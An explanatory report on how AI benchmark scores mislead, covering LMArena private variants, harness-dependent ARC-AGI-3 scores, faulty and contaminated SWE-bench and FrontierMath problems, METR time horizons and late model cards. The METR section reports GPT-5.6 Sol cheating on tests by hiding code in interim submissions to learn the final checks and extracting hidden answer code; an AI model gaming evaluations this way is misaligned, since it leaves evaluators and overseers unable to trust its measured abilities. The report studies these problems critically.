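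After the criticism, LMArena announced that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at the same time, it would mark the released model's rating as "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes. The label warns readers during the weeks when a launch gets most attention. But a company can avoid it by testing ten variants, which would still give it about three-quarters of the gain from luck that 27 would. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by publishing a limit, perhaps three variants at a time, and not letting developers withdraw scores.

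LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter variants if there was capacity, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025, counting image models. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from any university, and inferred that only some developers knew they could enter them. Universities may also have had fewer models to test.

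### Learning what the voters like

Private testing gives a company a choice of scores, and each battle also gives it a real visitor's question that it can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, not the 8.8% it said the study had claimed. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the study's two categories of open model gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

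The questions are useful because they repeat. More than 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To find out how much a developer could gain, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data and compared each with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the leaderboard. The Cohere model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no leaderboard data in the mixture, 42.7% when such data made up 30% of it, and 49.9% when it made up 70%.

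The team describes this as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI model, so the result does not show that ratings from human voters would rise as much. That objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. The same training did not improve scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to the leaderboard. They fell from 66.5% to 64.4% with the 30% mixture and to 65.9% with the 70% mixture, which suggests that the models had become better at the kind of question LMArena's visitors ask without gaining general knowledge.

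## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

OpenAI's two versions of o3 were different models, as were Meta's two Mavericks, but a single model can also get very different scores depending on the harness. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. OpenAI's announcement included only the higher score.

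### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to work out the rules by experimenting, then apply them over a series of levels that get harder. Each game waits for the next move, so fast reflexes don't help.

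ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. So when ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

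A level's score depends on how many moves the player makes, not on how long it thinks. If the reference human needed *h* moves and the AI system needed *a*, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%. The reference human is the middle-ranked tester among those who finished the level. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, gives the scoring formula in this form. A system that makes twice as many moves as the human earns 25%, and one that makes ten times as many earns 1%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has made five times as many moves as the human, at which point the level is worth at most 4%.

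Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the last is worth 5/15. A system that matches the human on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%, so the benchmark score is not the share of games completed. Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the human, since (1/1.26)² ≈ 0.63. It could also have played almost as efficiently as the human but got stuck on the last level of every game.

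### What the second harness adds

At first, ARC Prize kept the harness on its official leaderboard minimal because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of people who write software for one test. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, and the text of its reply carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize had already hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and had tested those harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The best score on the official leaderboard when the benchmark launched in March 2026 was 0.50%.

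OpenAI objected to part of this set-up in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

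In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises conversations that grow too long, a step it calls compaction. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's system for managing a long conversation. For Astra, that system kept the private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and used compaction. The table gives each run's cost to the nearest $100 and its score on the 55 games for commercial models.

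| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

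Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and the most reasoning. It was also cheaper to run with the adapter at every setting, presumably because it didn't have to work out the game again at each turn. Oddly, on the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model that cannot reason privately has to do its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

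Memory matters more as a task gets longer. Suppose a model working from its own notes has a 1% chance at each turn of leaving out something it will need later. It would have a 61% chance of getting through 50 turns without such an omission, but only a 5% chance of getting through 300. The model can rediscover a missing rule by experimenting, but that uses extra moves, which the scoring formula penalises heavily.

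OpenAI also published a statement from ARC Prize's president that Astra had beaten the human reference on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, not from the 99.9% run. Astra was efficient only in the number of moves it used. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

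### The case for each score

The Standard score is better for comparing models because only the model changes. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead mixes harnesses, putting Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote but did not mention that the other two scores came from a different one. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison with Sol. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

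However, a common harness favours models that write good notes and disadvantages models trained to rely on private reasoning. The human testers didn't have this disadvantage, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago. ARC Prize replies that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. That is a reasonable requirement for a test of general intelligence, but it is a poor reason to expect customers' results to resemble the Standard score.

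Customers who use Astra in ChatGPT or Codex get the memory features. Programmers who connect their own software can turn them on, and those who don't may get results closer to the Standard score. Anyone estimating risk needs the higher score, because someone who wants to misuse a model will turn on everything that helps. Even the 99.9% score comes from a fairly plain set-up. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and programs that predicted how guards would move.

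Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the Provider Adapter "inaccessible to rival developers", while TNW points out that it uses documented features that any programmer can switch on. Both can be true, because any OpenAI customer can use OpenAI's system with Astra, but Anthropic cannot run Claude on it. According to Noqta, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, rejects software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings open to all customers. OpenAI's two settings seem to meet that standard, because they were already in its products and helped Sol as well as Astra.

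It is less clear how far ahead of its competitors Astra would be if every model had a good harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. TNW reports that Nvidia also got Opus 5 through every level. These claims call for caution, because ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. But they make the gap between Astra's 99.9% and Opus 5's 30.2% useless as a measure of Astra's lead.

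### Saturated with one harness only

OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

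Whether the benchmark is saturated depends on the harness. In November, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The scores below come from ARC Prize's announcement, which thezvi quotes.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | 54.9% | 98.2% |

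The two November models score less than two points apart with the Provider Adapter, which is barely enough to rank them. They are 15 points apart on the Standard harness, where a future model could still gain 30 points. The cost of the Provider Adapter runs did fall, from about $19,000 for the September model's best run to $4,100 for the November one.

### Other rows in OpenAI's launch table

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test. The row is labelled as a "partial score" on an offline set, a selection of tasks that work without internet access. Partial credit can raise a score considerably. If every task had ten steps and a model always completed seven of them, it would score 70% with partial credit but 0% if only finished tasks counted. The stricter figure is more useful to a customer who needs whole tasks completed, such as filing an expense claim.

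The same row has 70.2% for Opus 5 and a blank for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest public model at the time. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it used Claude scores from the test's official settings, and that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. A reader who filled the blank from Anthropic's card would be comparing scores from different tasks, graded differently, under the same test name.

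On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI listed Astra at 57.9% and Fable 5.1 at 55.8%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, so a two-point lead does not establish which model is better. The version of the test affects scores much more. In June, Anthropic reported a score of 84.3% for the earlier Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while OpenAI listed the same model at 44.5% on version 4.0.

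Some scores come from a different model than the one named in the column heading. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI listed Fable 5.1 at 30.4% but noted that the score came from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also tested Astra without its usual safeguards, and it scored 42.4%. Neither score describes a public product. At launch, Astra refused customers' requests to write such attacks.

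A model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index can fall when the index changes version, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's September table used version 4.1.1, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 led with 65.7. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that by November the index was at version 5.0.1, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. OpenAI had therefore gained about five points on the same version of the index, although comparing the September and November headline scores would suggest a gain of only about one.

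Scores can also change after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI's pre-launch draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, not 99.9%. These two figures match the Provider Adapter scores at maximum and high effort, and OpenAI states that its table shows the best result at any effort, so it may have switched to the better of two existing runs. ARC Prize tests each setting only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

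Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, call this kind of thing "benchmaxxing", meaning that a company repeats a test under different conditions until its score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the checkpoint, harness and grading are still changing. He suggested that companies should have to explain what changed when they revise a published score. Readers could then see whether OpenAI had corrected a mistake or picked a better run.

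### Which charts to show

A company can mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to display. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 tests, and each model has an even chance of winning each test. There is a 75% chance that the company's model wins at least nine. The company could then publish nine accurate charts in which its model comes first.

For the GPT-6.2 launch, thezvi lists nine charts that compare OpenAI's models with others. In most of them, the best Claude scores are similar to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at a much lower price. He thinks the charts were somewhat selected to give that impression, though OpenAI published more results further down. The nine charts also include one that OpenAI did not lead, the Artificial Analysis index, in which Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65.

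OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 "at just 5% of the cost" on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra ran at its extra-high setting and Fable 5.2 at its maximum. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used.

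The missing tasks probably do not explain Astra's lead. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in September, and OpenAI says the new model scored 5.2 points more. If the September score still applies, GPT-6.2 Astra is at about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 at about 59%. Had Fable 5.2 earned full marks on all nine missing tasks, its score over the whole test would have been:

(113 × 59 + 9 × 100) ÷ 122 ≈ 62%

Astra would still be ahead by about 2.5 points. If Fable 5.2 had earned nothing on those tasks, Astra would lead by almost 10.

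The cost claim is weaker, because the last few points of a model's score are often the most expensive. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 scores 65 at maximum effort and 62 at extra-high effort, where it ties with Astra. thezvi saw no good reason in the cost chart to run Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. It would be fairer to compare the models at the same score or the same price.

OpenAI cut Astra's price per token by 20%, but the cost of a task on the Artificial Analysis index fell by 36%, from $6.24 to $4.00, so the price per token understates how much cheaper the new model is on that work. In September, the price per token overstated the increase in cost, because GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's but its tasks cost only about 75% more.

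Some qualities may not appear in any chart. None of the nine charts mainly tests writing, and Every, a company whose staff try new models on their own work before launch, found GPT-6.2 Astra "a real step back for writing". Nobody on the team who tried it switched to it.

### What a table has to state

A reader needs at least the settings below to compare two scores. The examples come from published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the models OpenAI compared with it.

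| Setting | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Test version, tasks and marking rule | On BenchCAD, the Claude scores come from a version of the test with three modifications |
| Harness, including memory and tools | Astra at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 98.6% |
| Reasoning effort | Astra on the Standard harness: from 17.5% to 62.7% |
| Extra instructions | On FrontierCode, OpenAI told Astra to avoid needless test files and follow the project's conventions |
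| Attempts per task | Astra on SRE-Bench: 88.0% in one attempt, 99.2% within four |
| Limit on the length of a run | GPT-5.6 Sol on recent ExploitBench flaws: 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns, 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |
| Refusals and fallback | On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused |

A table also has to include the exact model name, who ran the test and when, and any costs per task as well as per token. ARC Prize comes close to this standard. It publishes the reasoning level and token limit for every model it tests, calculates costs from retail prices, labels the harness, and gives models no extra tools unless it says so. But its testing policy limits each run to $10,000, and all twelve Astra runs in its September table cost more than that. Readers need the settings for each run because even a careful tester's general policy may not describe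 what happened.

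## SWE-bench Verified and METR's time horizons: tests that stopped ranking the best models

A results table can state all of these settings correctly and still mislead if the test is faulty or too easy. In 2026 this happened to two of the measures people had relied on most to track AI progress: SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and METR's time horizon. By the summer, neither could reliably rank the best models.

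### How SWE-bench Verified marks a code change

Each SWE-bench problem comes from the history of a real open-source Python program. Someone reported a fault, and a programmer submitted a change that fixed it. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The marking software then applies the model's change and runs two groups of tests that the model cannot see. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The second group already passed on the old code and should still pass if the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

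Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them. OpenAI tried to remove such cases when it created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original set and kept 500 that seemed fair.

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it chose 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible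 to solve.

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that the problem description left out. One set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, so a fix that gives the function any other name fails, however well it works. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three bugs, but the description mentions only one. The last seven had miscellaneous flaws.

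It is easy to misread 59.4% as the faulty share of the whole benchmark, which is much smaller:

138 ÷ 500 = 27.6% of the benchmark audited

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 faulty problems

82 ÷ 500 = 16.4% of the benchmark

OpenAI reviewed problems that good models kept failing, which are more likely to be ones that reject correct answers. The share of faulty problems it found was therefore likely to be higher than the share in the full benchmark. If 59.4% of all 500 problems had rejected every correct fix, no model could have scored above about 41%, but the best had already reached 80.9%.

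The true share could be somewhat higher than 16.4%, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. o3 reliably passed the tests for those problems, so probably few of them reject good work, but some could be too lenient.

A model that failed all 82 faulty problems and solved the rest would score 83.6%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview in April, which is about 470 problems. Even if all its 30 or so failures were on faulty problems, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. The engineers may have judged some problems too harshly, or the model may have been good at guessing what the hidden tests required or have memorized the answers.

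### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting named `edit_only` that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the setting.

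OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the answers and had 15 turns to get details from each model. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or their original fixes. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recited details of a fix when given only the problem's identification number. Because GPT-5 might have given the answers away in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check for this and manually reviewed the examples it published.

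The experiment shows that all three models had trained on some of the material, but not that their developers intended this, because the programs and their release notes are public and widely copied. OpenAI did not estimate how many points the memorised answers added, so its evidence does not fully support its conclusion that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure during training. When Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview might have memorised, the model kept most of its lead over Opus 4.6.

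Faulty questions make scores too low and contamination makes them too high, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. On SWE-bench Verified, they can make each other worse. When the hidden tests require a name that the task doesn't state, a skilled programmer fails, while a model that has memorized the name passes.

### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announces the same switch for its public dashboard. The best score on the new test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation.

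OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports broken tasks as a share of the whole benchmark, because an automatic filter first examined all 731 tasks. The filter flagged 286, which AI agents then inspected. A researcher reviewed the agents' findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

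The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the full set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too strict. OpenAI's totals are higher partly because they also count tasks with tests so lenient that an unfinished fix can pass. Tasks with this as their main fault make up 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Without them, OpenAI's totals fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the independent audit's range.

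Models could also look up fixes during the test, even if they hadn't seen them in training. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

FrontierMath had a higher error rate than either coding test. Epoch AI puts the rate at 43% for the first version of the main set (Tiers 1–3) and 40% for the hardest problems (Tier 4). The table shows the score a model would get if it failed every faulty problem and solved all the others.

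| Test | Faulty problems | Highest score without them | A reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.4% | 83.6% | 95.5% (Mythos 5) |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents' count | 27.4% | 72.6% | 80.3% (Mythos 5) |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers' count | 34.1% | 65.9% | 80.3% (Mythos 5) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, first version | 43% | 57% | 40.3% (GPT-5.2 Thinking) |

Mythos 5 scored above this limit on both coding tests, so it must have passed many faulty problems. On SWE-bench Pro, its score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, at least 56 more than remain after excluding those the agents counted as faulty. Lenient tests can explain about 30 of these extra passes. For the rest, the model must have guessed, remembered or found what the tests required, unless the audit was too strict.

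On FrontierMath, the errors seem mainly to have hidden ability. Epoch AI corrects for them in its capabilities index by rescaling old scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking this gives:

40.3 ÷ 57 ≈ 71%

OpenAI's launch figure suggested that the model failed most of the problems. It probably solved most of those with a correct answer key.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

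METR had a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

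To estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, METR had to decide how to count the runs in which the model cheated. An invented example shows how much this choice can change the estimate. Suppose a model solves 80% of eight-hour tasks without cheating. On 32-hour tasks, it cheats in 40% of runs, succeeds legitimately in 30% and fails in the other 30%. The table shows the results of fitting a curve like METR's through those two points, with METR's results for Sol in the last column.

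| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on 32-hour tasks | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for Sol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30% | 19 hours | 11.3 hours (5–40) |
| Discard | 50% | 32 hours | 71 hours (13–11,400) |
| Count as successes | 70% | 280 hours | Over 270 hours |

In the last row of the example, the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks. The curve falls so slowly that it doesn't reach 50% until 280 hours, almost nine times the length of the longest task.

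METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. This may be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding those runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year. METR also believes that the wording of its prompts can affect how often a model cheats. It doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

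Sol's rank depends on the same choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. At over 270 hours, it would seem far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

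### The ceiling at 16 hours

Even without cheating, a model could be too capable for METR's tasks to measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR has too few tasks of that length to show where such a model starts to fail.

Suppose two models both solve 90% of eight-hour tasks, but the first solves 80% of 16-hour tasks and the second solves 85%. The same kind of curve gives them horizons of about 52 and 215 hours, so solving one more 16-hour task in twenty makes the second model look about four times as capable.

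"At least 16 hours" therefore means that Mythos Preview would probably complete about half of 16-hour software tasks of the kind METR uses. It doesn't establish whether the model's horizon is 20 hours or 100, and it can't be used to calculate how quickly horizons are doubling. METR said it could still use its tasks to identify a model much more capable than the best known ones, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. But it does not consider measurements in this range robust enough for precise comparisons.

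### Tuning to the test, and Gemini 4 Argon

A developer can also improve a score by training a model on tasks like those in a test, even if the model never sees the answers. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* argues that this would have been easy with METR's tasks in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours. METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were public, so a developer might tune a model to them without meaning to. One reply was that the growth in horizons over six years, and similar growth on other data, does not depend on those few tasks. This is a good defence of the trend, though it gives less support to any single model's measured horizon.

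*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new flagship on 30 September 2026 as a model for "real-world coding". According to Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, people with direct access to the project said that the model did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for work. They called its coding uneven, and one said it wasn't particularly good at designing how websites and apps look.

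Google told Bloomberg it would be inaccurate to say the model was underperforming in areas such as coding. Another employee said there was a "large consensus" inside the company that Gemini 4 was at the frontier, and denied that it struggled with messy, real-world programming.

The sources on both sides are anonymous, and the complaint does not establish that Google tuned the model to tests. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* links Argon to "benchmaxxing", which here means adjusting the model itself to get high scores. But an untuned model could also disappoint people at work. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program marks it.

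Argon's coding results were also weaker than the complaint implies. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Argon trailed GPT-6 Astra on the programming test FrontierSWE v2 and Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A reader who looked past the headline scores could have guessed that Argon was not the best model for every programming task.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 on its Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra, while Google still restricted it to selected users. This outside test also used benchmarks, so it cannot show whether high scores carry over to ordinary work. Google made Argon generally available in mid-October. By then, the company was reporting that Argon had helped increase code submissions by AI agents by more than 35% and reduce the number of changes that had to be undone by nearly a third, according to Hindustan Times'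 *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*. The drop in undone changes is better evidence of practical use than another benchmark score, though the figure comes from the company selling the model.

A more direct check for tuning would compare Argon with its rivals on well-known tests, and then on new private tests of the same skills. If Argon's scores fell much further than the others', the charge of tuning would be hard to dismiss.

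### Can the ranking survive?

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because they have driven progress despite their faults. He argues in part that a ranking can be correct even when the scores behind it are misleading.

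A flawed test can still rank models if its faults affect every model in the same way. If 43% of the answers in a key are wrong, every model's score falls, but the better model should still solve more of the remaining problems. FrontierMath is a good example, since scores rose when Epoch AI corrected the problems but the ranking stayed similar. METR's time horizons also offered some support for this before they reached the ceiling. METR estimated that a single time horizon could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, but that comparisons between models had somewhat less error because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR saw little point in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

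Hardt's argument is weaker when a fault helps some models more than others. Take SWE-bench Verified, with its 82 faulty problems and 418 others. Suppose model A solves 80% of the others and none of the faulty ones, while model B solves only 75% of the others but remembers the answers to half of the faulty ones:

Model A: (0.80 × 418 + 0) ÷ 500 ≈ 67%

Model B: (0.75 × 418 + 41) ÷ 500 ≈ 71%

The model that is worse at programming ranks first. The same problem arises with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it cheated more than other models and its rank depends on how METR counts the cheating.

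A ranking may also be correct for one kind of work and wrong for another. Argon came first on the Vals Index, which combines tests in finance, law, tax and coding. It scored 68.9% to Opus 5.5's 67.0%, but it was behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench. If the staff who complained mostly write software, their experience is consistent with Argon's first place on that broader index.

A large lead is less likely than a small one to be an artefact of faulty tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.4 by 20 points, or about 147 tasks. Faulty tasks could explain that whole lead only if Mythos Preview passed about 147 more of the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken than GPT-5.4 did, which is possible but unlikely. Mythos 5 led Mythos Preview by 2.5 points on the same test, or about 18 tasks, and a few good guesses about hidden tests could account for that.

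## Models released without a card, and what published cards leave out

Auditors could find the faults in SWE-bench and FrontierMath because they had the problems and the answers. Outsiders learn how a developer tested its own model mostly from the model card or system card it publishes. In 2025, three companies released prominent models without a card, and one of them, OpenAI, never published one for its model.

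| Model | Opened to users | Card published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Google claimed at launch that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* says the announcement never mentioned safety, and calls the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. On 2 April, Google DeepMind told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that there was still no card a week later.

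Google then published a six-page model card. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under that policy, Google did not have to publish the full report while it called the model a preview, even though the public was already using it.

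British lawmakers objected that summer. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments. It had also promised to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government safety institutes, took part in the testing. A card that arrives three weeks late may satisfy the wording of such a promise, but it does not help anyone deciding at launch whether to use the model.

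OpenAI did not plan to publish a card for GPT-4.1 because it "is not a frontier model", a spokesperson told TechCrunch (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Some researchers accused the company of lowering its standards. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported the company's defence that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with it. OpenAI also promised to publish its internal safety results more often and opened a Safety Evaluations Hub for them.

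OpenAI's defence is fairly good on the question of the frontier. It released o3, a stronger reasoning model, two days after GPT-4.1, so a card for GPT-4.1 would have revealed little about the best AI of the time. The defence is a weaker reason for not giving customers a card. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as better at programming than some of its existing models, and people who build software on a model need to know how it fails, even if better models exist. OpenAI also decided for itself which of its models counted as frontier models.

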